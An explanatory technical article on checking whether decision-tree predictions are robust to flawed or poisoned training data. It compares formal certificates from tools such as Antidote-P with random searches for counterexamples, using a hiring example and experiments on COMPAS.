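# Searching for counterexamples to check formal robustness certificates against flawed training data

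## Background: flawed training data, bias sets and the two ways of checking a prediction

A machine-learning model learns to make predictions from records of past cases. Errors in these records may make some predictions wrong, and usually nobody knows which records are wrong. A researcher can check whether a particular prediction depends on such errors in two ways. The first is to prove that the prediction would have been the same wherever the errors were. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate. The second is to look for a counterexample, which is an altered version of the records, with some plausible errors corrected, from which the model would have learned to make a different prediction.

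Suppose a company uses a model to decide whom to hire. The model has learned from nine earlier candidates, and it rejects a new candidate who scored 3 on the company's test. She suspects that the company treated some of the nine unfairly, and she asks whether her rejection depends on those decisions. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) invented the nine records as a running example in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*. The company rejected the candidates who scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8, and hired those who scored 5, 6, 7 and 9. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, and this one can use only one question. The learner picks the question that makes the two resulting groups as uniform as possible, which here is whether the score is at most 3. The group with scores of 3 or less contains four rejections, and the other group contains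 four hires and one rejection. The model gives a new candidate the majority decision of her group, so it rejects the candidate who scored 3.

Real cases follow the same pattern. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied clinical predictions and found that standard methods for learning from mislabelled data can produce models that perform well across a population but expose individuals to what they call a "lottery of mistakes".

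A training set $T$ is a set of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ describes a case (here the test score and the candidate's race) and the label $y$ is the recorded outcome (hired or rejected). A learning algorithm takes $T$ and returns a model $h_T$, which assigns a label to any new input. Meyer and colleagues assume that the algorithm is deterministic, so the same data always give the same model. Without that assumption, retraining on identical records might change the prediction, so a changed prediction would not be evidence about the records.

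### Bias models and bias sets

The candidate's question can't be answered until someone states which errors are possible. A bias model $B$ is a rule that does this by mapping the training set $T$ to a set of training sets, the bias set $B(T)$, which represents all the datasets that might have existed if the data had been collected without error. $T$ itself always belongs to $B(T)$, since its records may be correct.

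Meyer and colleagues build their bias models from three components. The first, MISS, covers missing data, as when a survey has bypassed poor neighbourhoods. If up to $m$ records are missing, the bias set contains every dataset that adds at most $m$ records to $T$:

$$\text{MISS}_m(T) = \{T' \mid T' \supseteq T,\ |T' \setminus T| \le m\}$$

FLIP covers wrong labels, such as loan applications that a bank turned down out of prejudice. The descriptions of the cases stay as they are, and at most $l$ labels change. Writing $T_X$ for the descriptions without their labels:

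$$\text{FLIP}_l(T) = \{T' \mid |T'| = |T|,\ |T \setminus T'| \le l,\ T'_X = T_X\}$$

FAKE covers records that should not be there, whether an attacker planted them or the collectors sampled one group too heavily. The bias set contains every dataset that results from deleting at most $k$ records:

$$\text{FAKE}_k(T) = \{T' \mid T' \subseteq T,\ |T \setminus T'| \le k\}$$

A bias model starts from the flawed data and describes the changes that could correct it, so it adds records when some are missing and deletes records when some are fake.

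Each component also has a targeted form, which limits the errors to records that satisfy a condition $g$. If only women's records are likely to be missing, $\text{MISS}^g_m$ allows additions only where $g$ (gender = female) holds. In the hiring example, the company may have wrongly rejected one Black candidate. Two Black candidates were rejected, those who scored 1 and 8, so $\text{FLIP}^g_1$ yields a bias set of three datasets: the original, one with the first candidate's label corrected, and one with the second's corrected. Without the condition, $\text{FLIP}_1$ yields a bias set of ten datasets.

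Components can also be combined, each with its own limit. The order matters because if a record is added before a label is flipped, the new record's label can be flipped too. Meyer and colleagues prove that applying MISS, then FLIP, then FAKE gives the largest bias set, which contains every dataset that any other order could produce.

The definitions do not depend on why the data is flawed, so they cover both deliberate attacks and careless errors. An earlier paper from the same group, *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020), used only the deletion rule, to model data poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious records to the training set.

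Other kinds of error fit the scheme too. A later paper, *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), gives the examples of a scale that may be off by up to 5 grams and a salary dataset in which each woman may be underpaid by up to $10,000. One could instead suppose that the men are overpaid by up to $10,000, which produces a different bias set and possibly a different verdict on the same prediction. The paper concludes that no choice of bias model is neutral and recommends making it with experts on the subject. Any error in the bias model therefore carries over to the certificate. For example, if the company had wrongly rejected three candidates, a proof that allows for one mistake would not cover the case.

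### Pointwise robustness

With a bias set in hand, the candidate's question becomes precise. Meyer and colleagues call a learning algorithm pointwise robust on an input $x$ if

$$\text{there is a label } i \text{ such that } h_{T'}(x) = i \text{ for all } T' \in B(T).$$

Since $T$ is in the bias set, $i$ must be the prediction that the person actually received. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) arrived at the same idea from database research in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*. They define a "certain prediction" as one on which the models from all possible completions of an incomplete dataset agree.

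The hiring example is small enough to check by hand. Suppose first that the company may have wrongly rejected one Black candidate. The learner still splits on whether the score is at most 3 in all three datasets. Correcting the label of the candidate who scored 8 makes the upper group unanimous but doesn't affect predictions for the lower group. Correcting the label of the candidate who scored 1 leaves three rejections and one hire in the lower group, so most labels there are still rejections. The refusal is robust because the prediction is the same in all three datasets.

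Now suppose, with the same records, algorithm and candidate, that any one of the nine labels may be wrong. In one of the ten possible datasets, the earlier candidate who scored 3 is recorded as a hire. If the tree can split only on scores, the best split is now whether the score is at most 2, since that leaves three rejections on one side and five hires with one rejection on the other. The new candidate, who also scored 3, falls into the upper group and gets the job. The refusal is therefore not robust under this bias model, and the dataset with that one changed label is a counterexample.

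Much of the literature on robustness in machine learning concerns small changes to the input at the moment of prediction, not changes to the training data. A prediction can be robust to one kind of change and not the other. Under the targeted bias model, the refusal survives every permitted change to the training data, yet one more point on the test would have reversed it. Checking the effect of changes to the input is also easier, because the model stays fixed. When the training data vary, each dataset may produce a different model, so the analysis has to cover the training process as well. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) points out that exact certification of neural networks is already NP-hard with a fixed model, meaning roughly that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Allowing the training data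 to change adds to that difficulty.

A robust prediction can still be wrong, because the definition of robustness compares predictions with one another and not with the correct label. Meyer and colleagues warn that their tool may certify that a model will always give a person the wrong label. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) point out in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* that robustness can therefore be checked without the correct label, which is often unknown when the prediction is made.

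One can also find how many errors a prediction withstands, rather than fixing the number in advance. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) defines the certified radius of an input as the largest number $r$ such that changing $r$ or fewer labels never alters the prediction. The radius is zero for the candidate who scored 3, because changing one label was enough to alter the prediction. A proof of robustness gives a lower bound on the radius, and a counterexample gives an upper bound. For example, if changing five labels alters the prediction, the radius is at most four.

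### What a proof settles and what a counterexample settles

Pointwise robustness is a claim about every dataset in the bias set. A certificate has to account for all of them, but one dataset that changes the prediction is enough to refute the claim. Such a counterexample is also easier to check than a certificate. A reader can confirm that the dataset belongs to the bias set, run the learning algorithm on it once and compare the prediction with the one from the original dataset. Checking a certificate means trusting the mathematics and the program that carried it out.

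A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input for which a counterexample exists. Soundness is the minimum requirement, since an unsound certificate may be false. It does not guarantee usefulness, because a certifier that never certified anything would also be sound. Exactness is a stronger property, which means that, given enough time, the method either certifies or falsifies every input. Writers on software verification usually call this completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), for example, requires a complete verifier to produce a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use "exact" in a closely related sense, for a certificate that gives the true radius rather than only a lower bound on it.

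The certifier of Meyer and colleagues is sound but not exact. It uses an over-approximation, a simplified description that covers every possible outcome of training and may also cover some impossible ones. If all the outcomes in the description agree on the prediction, the real ones do too, and the input is robust. If they disagree, the input may still be robust, because the disagreement may come from an outcome that no dataset in the bias set could produce.

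This leaves three possible verdicts on an input. It is certified if there is a proof of robustness, falsified if there is a counterexample, and unresolved if there is neither. Li and colleagues' tool uses nearly the same labels ("Certified", "Falsified" and "Unknown"), and they liken certification to software verification and falsification to software testing. They suggest that users keep certified predictions and discard falsified ones, but they do not suggest what to do with unresolved ones, which can be the most common. When Meyer and colleagues added random testing to their certifier, many inputs from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, remained unresolved.

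If a person has been refused something, a certificate shows that errors of the stated kind and number did not decide her case, so she needs other grounds to contest the refusal. A counterexample gives her a list of records to check. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes this use. She would find the smallest set of training labels that could have tipped the outcome, and contest the decision if any of them is incorrect. In one of the paper's examples, changing two labels among thousands is enough to make a linear classifier classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. A counterexample shows that the prediction would change if certain labels were wrong, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

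### Why nobody tries every dataset

When the bias set is finite, an exact method is to train a model on each dataset in turn, stopping at the first one that changes the prediction and certifying the input if none does. The hiring example needed at most ten models. Drews and colleagues give a slightly larger example, with thirteen records of which up to two may be fake, and it takes 92 models.

The number then grows very fast. Meyer and colleagues consider a dataset with 1,000 women in which up to 1% of the women may have wrongly received a negative label. Ten errors do not sound like many, but there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to place them:

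$$\sum_{j=0}^{10} \binom{1000}{j} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{23}$$

Training a model on each of these datasets would take over eight billion years at a million models a second. Doubling the share of doubtful labels to 2% raises the number of datasets to about $3 \times 10^{41}$. Drews and colleagues proved robustness to 192 planted records for one image of a handwritten digit, which by enumeration would have required training around $10^{432}$ models. If records may be missing and a feature can take any real value, the bias set is infinite, so enumeration would never finish.

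A time limit makes enumeration practical but no longer exact. Li and colleagues use this time-limited version as a baseline, which returns "Unknown" if time runs out before it has checked every dataset.

Whether a shortcut exists depends on the learning algorithm. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new input the most common label among the most similar training records, Karlaš and colleagues found ways to check all completions of an incomplete dataset in linear or polynomial time, even though the number of completions is exponential. For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues prove that even deciding whether fewer than a given number of label changes could produce a chosen prediction is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. They instead compute a lower and an upper bound.

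## How a certificate covers every dataset in a bias set

A decision-tree learner uses its training records only by counting them. To choose a question, it counts how many records of each label fall on each side, and to make a prediction, it counts the labels in the group the new input falls into. A certifier can therefore work with ranges of counts instead of individual datasets. If one of five labels may be wrong, the number of hires among them is off by at most one, whichever label is wrong.

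Two tools build on this. Drews and colleagues wrote Antidote, which proves robustness to planted records. Meyer and colleagues extended it to MISS, FLIP and their combinations, and called the result Antidote-P. Drews and colleagues knew of no earlier work that verified robustness to poisoned data for any kind of machine-learning model.

Both tools use abstract interpretation, a technique Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving facts about programs. It runs a program on a description of many values at once. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds one, and we know only that the input lies between 2 and 5. Doubling gives something between 4 and 10, and adding one gives something between 5 and 11. Each operation has an abstract version, which takes a description and returns a description. The abstract version must be sound, meaning that its output covers every result the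 original operation could give. Drews (2020), in *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation*, defends applying such methods to machine learning on the ground that learning algorithms and models "are ultimately still programs". For Antidote, the program is the tree learner, and the description stands for all the training sets in the bias set.

### From counts to a set of labels

In the earlier example of nine hiring records, the bias model allows that the company may have wrongly rejected one Black candidate, either the one who scored 1 or the one who scored 8. Meyer and colleagues consider a new Black candidate who scored 7, whom the model hires, and ask whether it would have hired her whichever of the three possible datasets was correct.

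The ordinary learner starts from $\text{pr}_i(T)$, the share of records in $T$ that have label $i$. From the shares it computes the Gini impurity, which is 0 for a group with only one label and 0.5 for an even mix of two:

$$\text{imp}(T) = \sum_i \text{pr}_i(T)\,(1 - \text{pr}_i(T))$$

A question $\varphi$ divides the records into $T_\varphi$, where the answer is yes, and $T_{\neg\varphi}$, where it is no. Its cost is the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

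$$\text{cost}(T, \varphi) = |T_\varphi| \cdot \text{imp}(T_\varphi) + |T_{\neg\varphi}| \cdot \text{imp}(T_{\neg\varphi})$$

The learner picks the question with the lowest cost. Asking whether the score is at most 3 gives four rejections on one side, with impurity 0, and four hires and one rejection on the other, with impurity 0.32. The cost is $4 \times 0 + 5 \times 0.32 = 1.6$.

Antidote-P goes through the same steps with intervals in place of numbers, beginning with the shares. Let $c_i$ be the number of records with label $i$. If up to $l$ labels may be wrong, the share of label $i$ is lowest when as many flips as possible turn $i$ into something else, and highest when they turn other labels into $i$:

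$$\text{pr}_i^a(\text{FLIP}_l(T)) = \left[\frac{\max(0,\ c_i - l)}{|T|},\ \frac{\min(|T|,\ c_i + l)}{|T|}\right]$$

The limits of 0 and $|T|$ apply because nobody can flip more labels of a kind than the data contain. With four hires among nine records and any one label in doubt, the share of hires lies between 3/9 and 5/9. The targeted form counts only the records that meet the condition. Among the five candidates who scored more than 3, only the rejection of the candidate who scored 8 is in doubt, so the share of hires in that group is 0.8 if the rejection was right and 1 if it was wrong. Antidote-P represents this as the interval [0.8, 1], and the share of rejections as [0, 0.2]. In the group with scores of 3 or less, the interval for the share of hires is [0, 0.25].

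MISS works in the same way even though its bias set may be infinite. Adding a record with label $i$ raises the share of $i$, and adding any other record lowers it. The share therefore ranges from $c_i/(|T|+m)$, when none of the $m$ missing records has label $i$, to $(c_i+m)/(|T|+m)$, when all of them do. The features of the missing records matter only when a question divides the data, and there the tool allows for all $m$ records landing on either side.

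Impurity and cost follow by interval arithmetic. To add two intervals, one adds their lower ends and their upper ends. The product of two intervals without negative values runs from the product of the lower ends to the product of the upper ends. For the group with scores above 3 this gives

$$[0.8, 1] \times [0, 0.2] + [0, 0.2] \times [0.8, 1] = [0, 0.4]$$

and the same calculation gives [0, 0.5] for the other group. The cost of the question is then $4 \times [0, 0.5] + 5 \times [0, 0.4] = [0, 4]$.

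When scores are intervals, there may be no single question with the lowest score. Antidote-P therefore finds the lowest upper end among all the intervals, the least upper bound, and keeps every question whose interval starts at or below it. This never discards a question that the learner would have chosen on some dataset in the bias set. On any such dataset, the best question's actual score is no higher than that of the question that set the bound, so it is no higher than the bound. Its interval starts at or below its actual score, and therefore at or below the bound, so Antidote-P keeps it.

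In the last step, the tool takes each remaining question, finds the group that the new input joins, and compares the intervals for the labels there. It drops a label if another label's interval lies entirely above it, then collects the labels that remain across all the questions. If only one label is left, every dataset in the bias set leads to that prediction, which proves the prediction is robust. In Meyer and colleagues' worked example, the only remaining question is whether the score is at most 3. The candidate who scored 7 joins the upper group, where the share of hires is at least 0.8 and the share of rejections is at most 0.2. Only "hired" is left, so the tool certifies that prediction for her.

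A deeper tree repeats the procedure inside each group. Drews and colleagues noticed that Antidote never has to represent a whole tree, because one input follows only one path from the first question to a final group. Antidote tracks only the records that would follow that path, or each possible path if several questions remain.

### Why two remaining labels prove nothing

The worked example is simpler than the general procedure because it keeps only one way of dividing the candidates. The published formulas rule out none of the eight possible cuts of the nine scores. The smallest upper bound is 4, for the cut that separates scores of at most 3 from the rest, and every other interval starts below 4.

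One of the eight questions is whether the score is at most 7. Its cost interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.6. This question would put the new candidate in a group with three hires and four rejections, where one of the rejections may be wrong. The shares of hires and rejections then each lie between 3/7 and 4/7. Both labels remain possible, so there is no certificate.

Yet the prediction is robust. In all three datasets in the bias set, the learner chooses the question about scores of at most 3, and the candidate who scored 7 gets the job. The tree that would reject her exists only in the over-approximation. Across the three datasets, the question about scores of at most 7 always has a cost of at least 3.4, and the question about scores of at most 3 always has a cost of at most 3.1. With these exact ranges, the question about scores of at most 7 would be ruled out, all the remaining questions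 would lead to a hire, and the proof would succeed.

One doubtful label in nine is a far larger share than the experiments below allow, so the example exaggerates the problem, but the logic is the same at any size. When two labels remain, either some dataset in the bias set changes the prediction or the intervals were too wide. The output doesn't show which, so Meyer and colleagues call the result inconclusive. A list of two labels also isn't a counterexample, even when one exists, because it doesn't provide a training set to retrain on.

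### Where the precision goes

Part of the loss comes from treating quantities as independent when they are not. In the group with scores above 3, the impurity calculation multiplies the share of hires by the share of everyone else. The upper end of the result uses a share of 1 for hires and 0.2 for everyone else, which no dataset can have because the two add up to 1.2. The interval therefore reaches 0.4, although the real impurity is either 0.32 or 0.

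Drews and colleagues give an even simpler case. A group has seven white records and two black ones, and up to two records may be fake. The number of white records is between 5 and 7 and the total is between 7 and 9, so naive division gives a lowest white share of 5/9. That would require removing two white records from the numerator but none from the total. The true lowest share is 5/7. Their program avoids this error by calculating the extreme shares directly, which takes little computation. Meyer and colleagues prove that, for MISS, FLIP and FAKE taken individually, some dataset attains each end of the interval for the shares. In these cases the looseness enters later, in the impurity and the cost, and they suggest replacing intervals with a richer kind of description.

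The analysis also loses precision when the data are split. If up to 46 labels may be wrong in the whole dataset, the tool allows for 46 wrong labels in each of the two groups, because all of them could be in either one. Meyer and colleagues describe a tree whose first question splits the data in half, so a bias of 0.1% in the whole dataset becomes an effective 0.2% in each half. Some of this increase is justified, since the errors really could be concentrated where the new input lands, but the analysis is imprecise because it counts the allowance more than once. It can place 46 errors in one part of the data to change the first question and another 46 elsewhere to overturn a majority further down the tree, although no dataset in the bias set has 92 changed labels.

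A further difficulty arises when several questions remain, because the input could join a different group of records under each one. Antidote's simpler mode merges these groups into one description. Drews and colleagues illustrate the damage this does with nine records, one of which may be fake, and an input with the value 4. The remaining questions are whether the value is at most 3 and whether it is at most 4. The input joins the five records with values above 3 under the first question, or the five with values up to 4 under the second. The merged description consists of all nine records, of which any five may be fake.

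A verifier can also keep a separate description for each possibility instead of merging them, which Drews and colleagues call the disjunctive mode. They compared the two modes on 100 images of handwritten ones and sevens, using trees of depth 3 and up to 64 planted records among 13,007. The merging mode proved 15 predictions robust, and the disjunctive mode proved 52. The disjunctive mode raised the average time per image from 0.7 to 32 seconds and memory use from 150 to 1,650 megabytes. Antidote-P uses the disjunctive mode.

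The bounds are looser still for combined bias models, because even the intervals for the label shares are no longer exact. In an example from Meyer and colleagues' appendix, two records have label 0 and five have label 1. Two records may be missing and two labels may be wrong, but only one of the existing records with label 0 meets the condition for a wrong label. The lowest share of label 0 in any permitted dataset is 1/9, reached by adding two records with label 1 and flipping the one eligible label. The formula gives 0 because it counts the missing records both as having label 1 and as extra 0s that can be flipped.

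The tool also merges limits of the same type. If the user specifies that up to five women's labels and up to five men's labels may be wrong, the merged limit is ten wrong labels across both groups. The analysis therefore includes datasets with ten of the women's labels changed, which the user had excluded.

### How many predictions get a certificate

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on three datasets common in fairness research: COMPAS, Adult Income and Drug Consumption. For each, they chose the smallest tree depth at which one more level would improve accuracy by no more than 1%. The resulting trees are 64% accurate on COMPAS, 76% on Drug Consumption and 83% on Adult Income. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the tool certified under FLIP for different shares of possibly wrong labels. A dash means the run needed more than the available 96 gigabytes of memory.

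| Dataset | Training records | Tree depth | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 1 | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 2 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – | – |

For COMPAS, 0.05% is about two labels and 1% is 46. In Drug Consumption, 0.05% is less than one label, so the high rate in that column shows little, while 0.4% of Adult Income is 130 labels. The rates also fall in jumps, most sharply for Drug Consumption between 0.7% and 1%. A tree with a single question gives everyone in the same group the same prediction, so many people are likely to lose their certificates together.

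Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how well the best first question separates the labels. They measure this by impurity, or how mixed the labels still are after the question. Impurity per record is 0.45 for COMPAS, 0.35 for Drug Consumption and 0.30 for Adult Income, where 0.5 would mean an even mix on both sides. A few changed labels matter more when the groups are already close to evenly mixed. The explanation is plausible, but three datasets with different sizes and tree depths can't test it well.

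The certification rate also depends on the kind of error. At 0.4%, the tool certified 45.3% of COMPAS inputs when records might be missing, but only 20.6% when labels might be wrong. Flipping a label takes a record away from one side of the count and adds it to the other, so it changes the count more than adding a record does. The rate is higher under a narrower bias model. At 1%, it was 24.2% when only the positive labels of Black defendants were in doubt, compared with 3.0% when any label might be wrong. Rates also differed by race and sex.

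Some of the proofs cover more than $10^{30460}$ datasets. On black-and-white images of ones and sevens, Antidote-P certified 68% of test inputs for a bias set of this size, which contains the datasets that are possible if up to 1% of the training records might be missing.

The certification rate drops quickly as trees get deeper. With 0.1% of labels in doubt, the rate for COMPAS falls from 71.5% at depth 1 to 51.5% at depth 2 and 34.0% at depth 3. For Drug Consumption, where 0.1% is only one or two labels, it falls from 94.5% to 83.8% and then to 8.5%. By Meyer and colleagues' criterion, the extra levels add almost nothing to accuracy on these datasets. A user who wants certificates for data like these therefore has good reason to stop at depth 1, though this isn't an option for data that need deep trees.

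### What a proof costs

For COMPAS and Drug Consumption, a proof attempt typically took less than a tenth of a second. For Adult Income, one test input took 0.6 seconds and 0.01 gigabytes of memory with 0.1% of labels in doubt, 810 seconds and 9.7 gigabytes at 0.4%, and 5,200 seconds and 60 gigabytes at 0.6%. Meyer and colleagues attribute Adult Income's greater difficulty mainly to its number of distinct values, since each value adds a question for the tool to consider. Adult Income has 22,100 distinct values, Drug Consumption has 219 and COMPAS has 53.

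Deeper trees take longer to check because the disjunctive mode multiplies the possibilities at every level. In Drews and colleagues' experiments on black-and-white digits with up to 64 planted records, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 933 seconds at depth 4. Features with many possible values add more time, because the available questions depend on which records are genuine. If neighbouring records have the values 3, 4 and 7, the learner would normally cut halfway between neighbours, at 3.5 or 5.5. If the record with the value 4 is fake, 3 and 7 become neighbours and the learner could cut at 5, so the tool has to consider that question too. When Drews and colleagues used the same digits in shades of grey, every attempt at depth 3 exceeded the one-hour limit, even with 0.05% of the records in doubt.

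Drews and colleagues count a proof attempt as failed if the analysis leaves more than one possible label, runs out of memory or runs out of time. In the last two cases, the certificate is missing because the analysis stopped before reaching a conclusion about the input.

### What the uncertified inputs might be

At 1% bias, Antidote-P leaves 97% of the COMPAS test inputs without a certificate. Some uncertified predictions are certainly fragile. For example, when Drews and colleagues ran Antidote on Iris, a small dataset of flowers, it could prove very little for trees with one question. One of the final groups was an even mix of two species, so a single record could have changed the prediction for any flower in that group.

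Other uncertified predictions are robust, and a better analysis would prove it. Drews and colleagues compared their two modes on 100 digits. The merging mode left 85 without a proof, and the disjunctive mode proved 37 of those 85 robust. The uncertified COMPAS predictions could be of either kind. The COMPAS labels separate so poorly that one would expect many of the predictions to be fragile, but wide intervals would produce the same low certification rates even if the predictions were robust. To find out, one has to search for datasets that change the predictions and count how many of the uncertified inputs have such a counterexample.

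## How random testing works, and what it found on COMPAS

Random testing looks for a counterexample by drawing altered training sets at random and retraining on each one. The procedure needs a training set $T$, a bias model $B$, a learning algorithm and an input $x$:

1. Train a model on $T$ and record its prediction for $x$.
2. Draw a dataset $T'$ at random from $B(T)$.
3. Train a model on $T'$ with the same algorithm and obtain its prediction for $x$.
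4. If the two predictions differ, store $T'$ as a counterexample and stop. If they agree, return to step 2, until the time or the planned number of draws runs out.

Li and colleagues' baseline enumeration follows the same steps but also crosses each dataset off a list, and it can certify the input once the list is empty. Random testing keeps no list, so it can falsify an input but never certify one. Storing only the changes to the dataset is enough, and Li and colleagues' procedure returns only the records it removed.

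Software developers call this general idea property-based testing. *Designing Effective Property-Based Testing Frameworks* (Keles, 2026) describes it as a widely adopted kind of random testing that combines user-written logical propositions with automatically generated test cases. Here the proposition is that the prediction stays the same, and the test cases are training sets.

In the hiring example, suppose again that any one of the nine labels may be wrong and that the new candidate scored 3. Two of the ten datasets in the bias set overturn her rejection. One is the counterexample given earlier, which relabels the earlier candidate who scored 3 as a hire. The other relabels the candidate who scored 2 as a hire. The best question then becomes whether the score is at most 1, with a total impurity of 2.9 compared with 3.1 for the old question, and the new candidate joins a group with five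 hires and two rejections. If all ten datasets are equally likely, each draw has a one in five chance of finding a counterexample.

### How to draw the datasets

That chance depends on how the tester draws datasets. If the tester first tossed a coin to decide whether to change a label, and then picked which one, half the draws would return the original data and the chance of a counterexample would fall to one in nine. Always changing one label would raise the chance to two in nine.

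With thousands of records, a uniform draw almost always makes as many changes as the bias model allows. On COMPAS with 1% of the labels in doubt, about 99% of the datasets in the bias set have the full 46 changed labels, because there are many more ways to choose 46 labels than 45. A tester can instead pick the number of changes uniformly from 0 to 46, so that about half the draws make 23 changes or fewer. Those draws will usually change fewer predictions, but a small counterexample is more useful because the person affected has fewer records to check. A tester can also shorten a long counterexample by restoring the changed labels one at a time, retraining after each, and keeping a label restored if the prediction still differs from the original.

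Flipping each label independently with a probability of 1% changes 46 labels on average, but nearly half the draws change more than 46 and so fall outside the bias set. Those datasets are not counterexamples, even if they change the prediction. As long as the draws stay inside the bias set, their distribution affects only how quickly the search succeeds, not whether a counterexample is valid.

For a targeted bias model, the tester changes only records that meet the condition. For a combined model, the tester should draw changes in the order MISS, FLIP, FAKE, because that order gives the largest bias set.

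Missing records are harder to sample because the bias set may be infinite, in which case no distribution makes every possible record equally likely. One option is to copy the features of existing records and give the copies random labels. The new records are plausible but never contain a new combination of features, even though the people a survey missed may be unlike anyone it reached. Another option is to draw each feature separately from its whole range, which covers unusual combinations but also produces many absurd ones.

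The infinite number of possible new records is easier to handle for decision trees, because a tree only compares values with cut points. Two new records with the same label that fall between the same neighbouring values change the existing counts in the same way. They differ only in exactly where a new cut between those neighbours could lie. A tester can therefore place new records at the existing values, between them and beyond them.

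*Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2018) describes a similar approach in a tool for testing software verifiers. The tool supplements random constants with those that appear in the program, the numbers one above and one below them, and extreme values such as the smallest possible integer.

The last choice is whether to use each retrained model to test one input or all of them. A model trained on $T'$ can classify every test input, so 10,000 retrained models are enough to test 100 people against 10,000 datasets each. Separate draws for each person would take a million models. However, sharing models makes all the results depend on the same draws, so one dataset may by chance provide counterexamples for many inputs.

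The saving hardly matters for a tree with one question, which trains very quickly, but it can make random testing feasible for other algorithms. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Li and colleagues count choosing how many neighbours to consult as part of training. They write that this choice may take 30 minutes on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Repeating it in full for 10,000 datasets would take about seven months on one machine.

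### 10,000 altered datasets and 100 defendants

Meyer and colleagues used random testing on COMPAS to check whether the differences in certification rates between groups of defendants came from the data or from their own intervals. They picked 100 test inputs at random and tested 10,000 altered datasets at each of four levels of label error. They do not report how they chose which labels to flip, or whether they tested each retrained tree on all 100 inputs, although their wording suggests that they did. They tested only FLIP, so they did not have to sample from an infinite set.

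| Labels that may be wrong | Number of labels | Certified (whole test set) | Falsified (sample of 100) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23 | 9.3% | 4 | 86.7% |
| 1% | 46 | 3.0% | 15 | 82.0% |
| 2% | 92 | at most 3.0% | 27 | 70–73% |
| 3% | 138 | 0% | 32 | 68.0% |

Meyer and colleagues give the first and last figures in the right-hand column and call them the gap between the certified and the falsified rates. By this they mean what remains after subtracting both rates from the total. At 0.5%, that is $100 - 9.3 - 4 = 86.7$, whereas the difference between the two rates would be 5.3 points. At 3%, a gap of 68.0 with 32 falsified inputs implies that the tool certified nobody. The same subtraction gives 82.0 at 1%. At 2%, the certified rate cannot exceed the 3.0% at 1%, because the intervals only widen as more labels come into doubt, so the gap lies between 70 and 73.

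The subtraction combines certified rates from the whole test set with falsified rates from the sample of 100, so 86.7% is not the unresolved share of either group. Although 9.3% of the test set is certified, the sample could easily contain six or twelve certified people. The falsified counts are also rough estimates for the whole test set. The 95% confidence interval is 1% to 10% for 4 in 100, and 23% to 42% for 32 in 100. These uncertainties are small compared with the gap, which would be wide on any reasonable estimate.

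Falsified inputs become more common as more labels come into doubt. Each bias set contains the smaller ones, so a counterexample found at 0.5% is also a counterexample at 1%, 2% and 3%, and a tester can reuse it at those levels without searching again.

### Why the 100 results are not independent

The calculation uses the 9.3% certified rate for trees with a single question, so the retrained trees presumably had one question too. Such a tree makes the same prediction for everyone with the same answer, so a retrained tree that changes the prediction for one person usually changes it for many others.

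This happens either when the retrained tree asks a different question or when the question stays the same but the majority on one side changes, which gives everyone on that side a new prediction. If the question never changed, a search could falsify only nobody, everybody, or everyone on one side. The two sides of the sample add up to 100, and no two of the counts 4, 15, 27 and 32 do, so at most one of these counts could be the size of a side. At three or more of the four levels, then, some retrained trees must have asked a different question.

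When retraining changes a test in the decision tree, the prediction can change for a whole group of people. Suppose the original tree tests whether a defendant has at most two earlier offences, and the retrained tree tests whether he has at most three. Everyone with exactly three moves to the other branch and gets the other prediction. Because COMPAS has so few distinct feature values, such groups can be large.

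The 32 people falsified at 3% may therefore reflect only a few different changes to the tree, and one dataset could in principle account for all of them. The counts can still be used to estimate how many people have a fragile prediction, but the experiment is a much smaller trial of random testing than its 100 inputs suggest. A deeper tree would divide people more finely and might give quite different results.

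### Precision and soundness

A certifier is unsound if it issues even one false certificate. It can also be imprecise, which means it fails to certify some robust inputs, and the degree of imprecision varies.

If a search finds a counterexample for a certified input, the certificate is false, provided that the tester drew from the right bias set and retrained with the right algorithm. If it finds one for an uncertified input, withholding the certificate was correct. If it finds none for an uncertified input, either the input is robust and the certifier was imprecise, or the search missed a counterexample.

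Klinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to programs that check other programs. Some of these checkers examine only part of what a program can do, so any error they find is real. Any other checker that declares the same program safe is therefore unsound. When a partial checker finds no error, Klinger and colleagues draw no definite conclusion about whether the others are imprecise, because the partial checker may have missed an error. Random testing is also a partial checker, since it tries only 10,000 of an enormous number of possible datasets.

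The COMPAS experiment limits how much of Antidote-P's low certification rate can be due to imprecision. At 3%, the tool certified nobody, but at least 32 of the 100 people had fragile predictions, which no sound certifier could have certified. At 1%, counterexamples account for 15 of the roughly 97 people in every 100 without a certificate, and at 0.5%, for 4 of roughly 91. Wide intervals may explain some, all or none of the rest. The experiment cannot prove that Antidote-P was imprecise on any input, because that would take a proof of robustness from another method.

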